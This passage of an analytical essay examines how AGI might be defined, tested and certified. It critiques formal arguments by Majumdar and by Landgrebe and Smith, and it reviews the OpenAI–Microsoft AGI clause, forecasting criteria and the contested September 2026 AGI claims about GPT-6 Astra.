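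| Off, on, off | Change | 12.5% | 5% |

With equal weights, both learners are right half the time. No other rule would do better, because for any two days the learner has seen, the lamp is on next in one pattern and off in the other. With the weights in the last column, the first learner is right 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent.

The result assumes that every possible pattern counts equally and that the score covers only cases the learner hasn't seen. Equal weighting is a strange standard, because people can't meet it either. A daily yes-or-no outcome has 2^100 possible patterns over 100 days, and nearly all of them look like coin tosses, which people can't predict. The argument therefore fails at its first premise, since nobody who calls people generally intelligent means that they do well on every possible problem.

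*The Relativity of AGI* (Angshul Majumdar, 2026) uses no-free-lunch results to show that "general" has no meaning without a stated range of tasks. The paper adds that requiring a system to solve every problem is also hopeless, because no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop.

### AGI relative to a distribution and a budget

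Majumdar's remedy is to define AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution *μ* that gives how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget. The budget limits computing, memory, practice, time and the use of tools. A system counts as an AGI if it meets nine conditions, the first of which is breadth. For a task drawn at random from *μ*,

probability that the score is at least *θ* ≥ 1 − *δ*.

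With *θ* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.05, the system must score at least 0.7 on 95 percent of tasks. It must also learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, cope with small changes, pursue goals, use tools well, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints. There is no human baseline, because Majumdar thinks people differ too much to provide one.

Majumdar's first theorem states that the same system can be an AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. It assumes only that the system scores higher on some tasks than on others. He proves it with two distributions, one with all its weight on a task the system does well and the other with all its weight on a task it does badly, with the pass marks set between the two scores. The proof is sound, but each distribution tests only a single task, which nobody would call a test of generality.

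He concludes that a claim of AGI without a distribution is undefined, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". The first conclusion is fair, but the second is fair only for forecasts that leave the distribution out. A forecaster could specify the tasks that Americans did for pay in 2025, just as a car's speed can be measured relative to the road.

**Fragility.** Majumdar argues that a tiny change in the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. He measures change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. If a system fails at least one task, then for any distance greater than *δ*, some distribution within that distance of the original violates the breadth condition. He proves this by giving the failed task more weight.

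Majumdar describes such shifts as "arbitrarily small", but his theorem requires them to exceed the share of failures that the definition allows. If a system may fail 5 percent of tasks and fails 2 percent, the failed task has to take over slightly more than 3 percent of the workload before the system loses its status. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the system already fails the full 5 percent.

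Average scores are even more stable. If scores run from 0 to 1, a shift of total variation distance *e* can change the average by at most *e*, because it affects at most that share of the workload and each affected task's score can change by at most one point. A system that averages 0.90 will average at least 0.88 after a shift of 0.02, but it might average only 0.60 after a shift of 0.30. The danger therefore comes from large shifts, which are fairly common. For example, a company that moves its assistant from invoices to complaints may have changed nearly the whole distribution of tasks.

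The robustness theorem concerns small changes to tasks, such as rewording a question. It assumes that some permitted change lowers the score by more than an agreed amount on a nonzero share of tasks, and it concludes that the system isn't robust. The last step of the proof works only if the definition of robustness allows no such failures. If the definition allows them on 5 percent of tasks and rewording causes them on 1 percent, the system passes.

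Majumdar also considers a system that practises on *n* tasks drawn independently from the distribution. The expected gap between its average on those tasks and its true average is at most

√(2*I* ÷ *n*),

where *I* is the amount of information that the trained system contains about its practice tasks. With *I* = 5 and *n* = 1,000, the gap is at most 0.1. Majumdar infers that if *I* is small, good results in practice can't reliably certify broad transfer. The formula supports the opposite inference. A small *I* may limit how much the system learns, but it also makes the practice results a better guide to how the system will do on other tasks from the distribution.

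### Whether certification is undecidable

Majumdar claims that no computer program can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No procedure can always recognise an AGI from its code, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program will eventually stop, which is impossible. Someone could combine any program P with an AGI so that the AGI starts only after P finishes. The combined program is an AGI if P stops and does nothing useful if P runs forever, so checking whether it is an AGI would also determine whether P stops.

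Majumdar's theorem assumes that systems and tasks have finite descriptions and that a simulator can run any permitted system on any task within the budget. It also assumes that AGI status depends only on behaviour, and that some permitted systems have it while others lack it. Under these assumptions, no procedure can both always finish and correctly decide, for every permitted system, whether it is AGI.

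But a time limit removes the difficulty that Rice's theorem depends on. If each task has a deadline of an hour and P takes two hours, the combined program has failed, and a tester can see this by waiting an hour. With a finite set of such tasks and a computable score, the tester can run them all and calculate the score. If the system makes random choices, it can make only finitely many in an hour, so a tester could in principle check every combination. All of Majumdar's hypotheses can hold in this case, yet certification is decidable. The error in his proof is to treat a system that exceeds its time limit as a computation that never ends, even though the simulator could stop and record a failure.

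The same method nearly works for an infinite set of tasks. Because each task has a finite description, some finite part of the set has 99.9 percent of the total weight. A tester who knows the weights can test the system on that part and find its average score to within 0.001. The result would be inconclusive only for a system whose average is that close to the pass mark.

Even where the theorem holds, it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A tester usually has to judge one system and may answer "not shown". Engineers often prove useful facts about particular programs, although no tool can do so for every program. This also weakens Majumdar's conclusion that an AI can't improve itself by certifying its successors, because the AI could improve a great deal by relying on good evidence about each successor.

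The practical obstacle is the time and labor that testing takes. A million one-hour tasks would take one copy of a system 114 years, or 1,000 copies about six weeks, and someone would still have to mark the results.

### What a random sample can establish

Sampling is much cheaper. If a system has a true failure rate *f*, it passes *n* independently drawn tasks with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

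*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Tasks drawn, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The test is still useful if the system fails a few tasks. With one failure in 300 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6 percent, and with three it is about 2.6 percent.

Testing a sample of tasks can estimate generality as Dhar and colleagues define it, but the estimate is reliable only if testers draw the tasks at random, decide how many to use before they see any results, and mark the answers correctly. The system must also not have trained on the tasks.

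Testing on a sample certifies a system only for the distribution the sample came from, but testers can extend the result to a slightly different distribution, because the failure rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two. If the failure rate is below 1 percent and next year's workload differs by at most 0.02 on that measure, the failure rate will stay below 3 percent. The calculation doesn't limit the failure rate on a kind of work that the old distribution left out.

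A low failure rate can also hide a missing ability. Suppose event planning makes up 0.5 percent of the tasks and the system fails every such task. A sample of 300 tasks would include no event planning about 22 percent of the time (0.995 to the power of 300), so the system could get a perfect score. To certify breadth, testers should sample each kind of work separately. With 50 kinds of work and 300 tasks of each, they would need 15,000 tasks, and someone would have to justify the choice of those 50 kinds.

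Another of Majumdar's theorems seems to rule out even this. He argues that no finite record of tests can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible distribution. His proof compares a distribution on which the system meets the breadth condition with one that includes a failed task slightly more often than the definition allows. He claims the two are so alike that no decision rule can tell them apart more reliably than guessing, however many tasks the tester draws.

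A tester can easily tell the two distributions apart. Suppose the system passes every task in the first, and the task it fails makes up 6 percent of the second. The chance of drawing 300 tasks from the second without including the failed task is about one in 100 million. Testing is difficult only when a system's failure rate is close to the 5 percent threshold. To tell a failure rate of 4.9 percent from one of 5.1 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error either way, a tester would need well over 100,000 tasks. Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by leaving a gap between the pass and fail cutoffs. For example, they could certify systems that fail less than 2 percent of tasks, reject those that fail more than 5 percent, and report the rest as undecided.

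### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

If AGI were impossible, every certificate would be false, however carefully testers drew their samples. Landgrebe and Smith make this claim in its strongest form. They argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, for the following reasons:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone, or some training process, can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it.
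2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, whose behaviour is non-ergodic.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking across many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged across all players, money grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 90 percent of the original stake, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, someone who started with $100 and won half the time has about 50 cents.

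Machine learning assumes that new cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life never provides such a distribution, so good performance in the past does not guarantee it in the future.

They reject the reply that large neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorem behind this reply shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate. They also reject the reply that brains are physical systems that a computer could simulate. They agree that the mind is physical, but a simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

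These replies are reasonable, but the third premise remains doubtful. The bet is non-ergodic, yet a program of a few lines models it well. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems lack such regularity, but then non-ergodicity alone can't establish their conclusion. A difference between the training data and later cases isn't enough either, because a small shift may lower an average score only slightly. Their argument requires shifts that are large and that learning can't handle.

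The first premise is also too strong for AGI as most researchers define it. A system can do what people do without reproducing the whole process by which they do it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models that produce mostly correct syntax. Researchers will have to find out by experiment how far partial models can go.

They predict that tests with continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, users must constantly type ones that no model has seen, and the models often answer them well. They may mean instead that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training. GPT-6 Astra's success on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 counts somewhat against that too, although Astra may have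 practised on similar games.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that contaminated or faulty tests don't support their thesis, because a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. They say that audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but give no reason to think it impossible. Their claim therefore depends on the argument about complex systems, and success on the renewed tests they propose would be evidence against it.

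### Inferring generality from converging evidence

Scientists accept many conclusions that no single test could prove, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*. Their central claim is that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). They argue that people judge one another's general intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that machines should be judged the same way.

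Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues think leading language models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026 and that this was enough to show general intelligence, since we credit people with it on much weaker evidence. They consider any exact threshold arbitrary but think people can recognise clear cases without one.

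Passing varied tests is stronger evidence of generality than passing similar ones. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is general, and a general system is three times as likely as a narrow one to pass each of five tests. If the tests are independent, five passes raise that probability to 98 percent. If all five measure the same skill, they amount to one test and raise it only to 43 percent. This matters because scores on common AI benchmarks tend to rise together, and much of the evidence in the second tier consists of written problems that a model can finish in one session.

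Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they mention, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, without showing any wider power of reasoning. In a comparison of how people and language models judge news sources, the models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but were confident in cases where the people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

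The pigeons are a reminder that success on new items of one kind is narrow evidence. The news experiment is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues than it seems, because the difference between people and models showed up in their answers once the researchers looked at confidence as well as verdicts. The experiment is a reason to use more searching tests rather than to distrust behaviour as evidence.

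In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) denies that people and models are comparable. He argues that engineers know a language model works by predicting the next token, which explains its behaviour without assuming that it understands anything, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour the known mechanism can't fully explain. No machine could meet this condition, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. Explaining how a machine works also doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, just as a complete explanation of the human brain wouldn't show that people lack it.

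The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if the shopper knows that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a fluent answer is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine built to produce such answers than when it comes from a person. Maudlin is right, and this undermines the claim that identical evidence should always lead to identical conclusions. We need more evidence, and more varied evidence, to judge that a machine is intelligent than to judge that a person is, but it doesn't follow that no amount would be enough.

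The evidence needed also depends on what "general" means. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Remembering a colleague's instructions from last week is one of those tasks, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. One reader of Daily Nous replies that people with similar memory disorders still have general intelligence. They do, and this is a good defence of the claim that such a model is intelligent. But a person who forgot every conversation overnight could not do most jobs without a lot of help. The same evidence could therefore justify calling a system generally intelligent and still be too weak to certify that it has the range of abilities people usually expect of an AGI.

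## Who declares AGI, and by what rule

Researchers can leave their disagreement about what counts as AGI open, but people who have signed a contract that depends on AGI, or asked forecasters to predict its date, need a rule and somebody to apply it.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter gave the only public definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute between two companies.

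In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a more concrete rule. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were due. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, those profits came to about $100 billion.

This is a strange definition of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed profitable drugs might meet it, while a general system with ten equally good competitors might not, because competition would drive down the price of its work. The rule makes more sense as a term in an investment contract, since Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay early investors everything they were due. Someone still had to judge whether a system met the rule, because its ability to generate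 $100 billion is a prediction about future profits, and the two companies could easily have predicted different amounts.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI could trigger the clause alone until October 2025. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Under the published terms, the panel could reject a declaration by OpenAI but could not make one itself. The table shows what depended on the panel's verdict and what replaced those terms six months later.

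| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
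| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in whether AGI was declared. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report on the April deal. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year, a verified declaration would have freed it from paying Microsoft $10 billion of that. Neither company could judge neutrally, which is a good reason to appoint outsiders. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, disclosed its criteria or said what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made it clear that they had no shared definition.

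In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it remained the same. Two months later they changed the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the wording the same way. It is less clear what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which also depended on the panel.

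OpenAI said the change was meant to provide greater predictability. The AGI clause had limited Microsoft's share of the revenue. A date and a maximum sum now limit it instead, and an accountant can check both. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies evidently preferred a date to a decision about whether a machine was generally intelligent.

### What forecasters are asked to predict

A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding when the event has happened. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. In both, forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a system that meets a list of conditions.

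| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, and reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects |
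| Programming | None | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest, and the SAT is an American university admissions exam. In a Winograd schema, the system has to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too wide". A single unified system has to meet all the conditions for a question. A developer can't package several specialised programs together, because the system should be able, for example, to explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game.

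The four-year gap between the two dates probably comes mostly from the questions' different rules, since both questions are on the same site and each has between 1,800 and 2,000 forecasters. The robot requirement alone could account for much of the gap, because dexterity has been one of the slowest abilities to develop.

The earlier date, August 2028, may look late, given that chatbots have passed short Turing tests and models now solve research-level mathematics. One explanation is that the system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, so it could fail this condition however good it was at mathematics. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a company has little commercial reason to have its best model play a 1984 video game for 100 hours. The date is therefore partly a forecast of when a developer will choose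 to run the tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), would count AGI as having arrived when most members of its expert panel agree that it has. Panel members are to define AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

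Because of that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although multiplying two medians gives only an approximation. Their forecast must therefore reach 50 percent some time after 2050.

The three dates are consistent with one another. A system might explore the video game and pass the exams in 2028, assemble the car in 2032, and for many years afterward still be a worse actuary or speech therapist than the best tenth of people in those professions. The institute's definition is especially hard to meet because it covers every occupation, so a system that fails at one doesn't meet it. It doesn't require a robot, yet its date is much later than that of the Metaculus question that does.

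The rules explain only part of the gap. The forecasters are also different people, and the institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. All of these figures predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

One clear advantage of a majority vote over a list of tests is that developers can't train a model on it. But the result depends on who is on the panel, and a forecaster has to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology. If members become stricter as they get used to capable machines, AGI will be declared later even though the written definition stays the same.

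### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's launch materials for Astra made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, made the claim at a press briefing on 3 September, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

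When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans*. A few months earlier, a declaration by OpenAI would have gone to an expert panel and could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money. Now it had no known contractual effect. Huxiu also notes that three OpenAI executives gave different answers: one expected AGI by the end of the year, another put the company 80 percent of the way there, and Brockman called it a spiritual concept.

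Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips. In the same post, Huang also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them and that 400,000 processors would come online next.

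Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang had also declared AGI in March. That time he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. The two declarations are hard to reconcile, because if AGI already existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September. Investors were unmoved by the second declaration, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

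Huang could be right, but his commercial interest means other people need a way to check his claim, and neither he nor Brockman named a definition or a test. Within hours, in remarks that Forrester quotes, Gary Marcus said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Other researchers were sceptical of the claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Failing on an optical illusion would be weak evidence against the claim, much weaker than failing to remember yesterday's lesson. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, argued that OpenAI's own definition exposed serious flaws in the claims.

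Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. This is a weak objection on its own, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be very general. His stronger objection was that Astra lacked a creative spark.

In a commentary, Huxiu argues that the size of the disagreement over Astra shows it isn't AGI, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would have ended the dispute. This doesn't follow, since people who mean different things by "AGI" can go on disagreeing about any system, however capable, as the dispute over the chatbots of 2023 showed.

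### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. The society noted that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, so it collected the available evidence instead of issuing a verdict. Some of the main entries and results are below. OpenAI reported most of the benchmark scores itself, but ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 independently.

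| Test or benchmark | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional tasks in real software | 59.3% |
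| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench, workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Of the proposed standards, Astra came closest to meeting ARC-AGI-3, where with the adapter it usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. But ARC Prize had never offered a high score as proof of AGI. Nobody had run the imitation game or the Lovelace Test on Astra, though the missing imitation game result hardly matters because earlier models had already passed short versions. Without a body, Astra could not take Wozniak's coffee test on its own. The society also found no direct evaluations of Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

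The other benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI, so Astra neither passed nor failed them. They are still relevant to OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard divides into two requirements: competence across different kinds of work, and the autonomy to do it without step-by-step direction. Astra made clear progress on the second. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests workflow automation, compared with Sol's 18.1 percent. But a system with that AutomationBench score is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work, although confirming this would require human scores on the same tasks, which these figures don't include.

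Goldstuck suggests a simpler demonstration. If OpenAI believed Astra was AGI, it could have given the model the launch documents and let it run the press briefing. This would have been an informative test, because reporters ask follow-up questions that nobody can fully prepare for. But it would have covered only one afternoon's work, mostly conversation, which is what such models do best.

The society also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. The proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI disclosed within days of the AGI claims, came from a more capable internal model, so it can't count as one of Astra's abilities. The charter defines AGI as "systems", so OpenAI could still argue that the proof brings the company closer to AGI. But Brockman's claim was about one model, and he would need evidence about that model to support it.

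In the ARC-AGI-3 test, the adapter gave Astra no advice on how to play. That result fits poorly with warnings, reported by Live Science, that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence.

Events after September didn't settle the matter. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. By December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, so anyone who called the first Astra an AGI because of its score there would have to call Claude Fable 5.2 one too. A government could apply the capability thresholds OpenAI proposed in November without deciding whether any model is an AGI.

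### Moving the standard

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit itself. Musser writes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart. He says companies working on AGI are now trying to remove it.

Standards have to change when they turn out to measure the wrong thing. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high needs replacing whether or not the patient has a fever. Similarly, one way to judge a change to an AGI test is to ask whether the reason for it would still hold if the system's result had been the opposite.

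The Turing test is the best-known example. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls it defunct and asks for a new test. Critics found flaws in it long before any language model took part. Block explained in 1981 how a machine might pass without intelligence, and Bringsjord and colleagues objected in 2001 that the test rewarded trickery. More recent experiments supported them, since GPT-4.5 went from failing to passing when told to act like a slangy young person. These flaws would be reasons to distrust the test even if every model had failed it. Someone could complain that people lost interest in the test just as machines began to pass it, but that is fair only against those who accepted the test until a machine passed and then dropped it without giving a reason.

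Forrester accuses critics of Astra of moving the goalposts to avoid admitting that AGI has arrived. Its main example is Marcus, who judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet and not by the definition he had helped write. In a post on the launch, reproduced on the forum page *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. Marcus can answer that the tasks are older than the definition, so he didn't invent a harder standard to avoid a verdict. But he did choose the harder of two standards he had helped write, and it would have been better to apply both.

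A different form of the charge could be made against Todd. Before Astra's release, he guessed that even a score of 100 percent on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to benchmark. He can't have written this to escape an awkward result, since no system was near 100, and he may well be right. But if a standard always allows for one more unmeasured ability, no system can ever be shown to meet it. He proposes tracking specific achievements instead, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost. People could see whether a system had achieved these, and success would settle the argument.

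The opposite charge is that OpenAI adjusts the meaning of AGI to claim success. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, a few months before it became central to the new agreement with Microsoft. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point, which makes the goal very easy to reach.

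OpenAI has a partial answer, because the $100 billion figure and the panel were contract terms, never meant to replace the charter's account of AGI. About four months before Brockman spoke, the company also gave up the financial advantage of declaring AGI, so it can't have been trying to end its payments to Microsoft, though it could still have wanted publicity or investment. Neither point defends Brockman's description of AGI as a spiritual concept, which no test result could count against. The charter's definition is vague, but critics such as Johnson can at least compare Astra with it.

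Todd worries about the effects of a lenient standard, and calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that AGI is already here. People who hear this and see that their lives have hardly changed may conclude that AGI was never very important, and then pay less attention to warnings about more capable systems. This is a reasonable concern and a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular system is AGI.

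ARC Prize has both raised and relaxed its standards. It replaces each benchmark with a harder one as systems improve, so critics could accuse it of avoiding a verdict on AGI. But it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when the best score was below 1 percent, that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. After the launch, it relaxed the human baseline and began reporting results from harnesses that use a developer's own features. Critics could accuse it of helping a company reach a verdict of AGI, but it publishes these results beside the standard scores, so readers can see how much the harness contributes.

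ARC Prize's next benchmark may be harder to defend. The organization is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops better versions of itself. It defines AGI by the skills that humans can acquire, and it has always supported its tests by showing that ordinary people could pass them. If ordinary people can't pass the new one, a system could fail it and still be an AGI by ARC Prize's definition.
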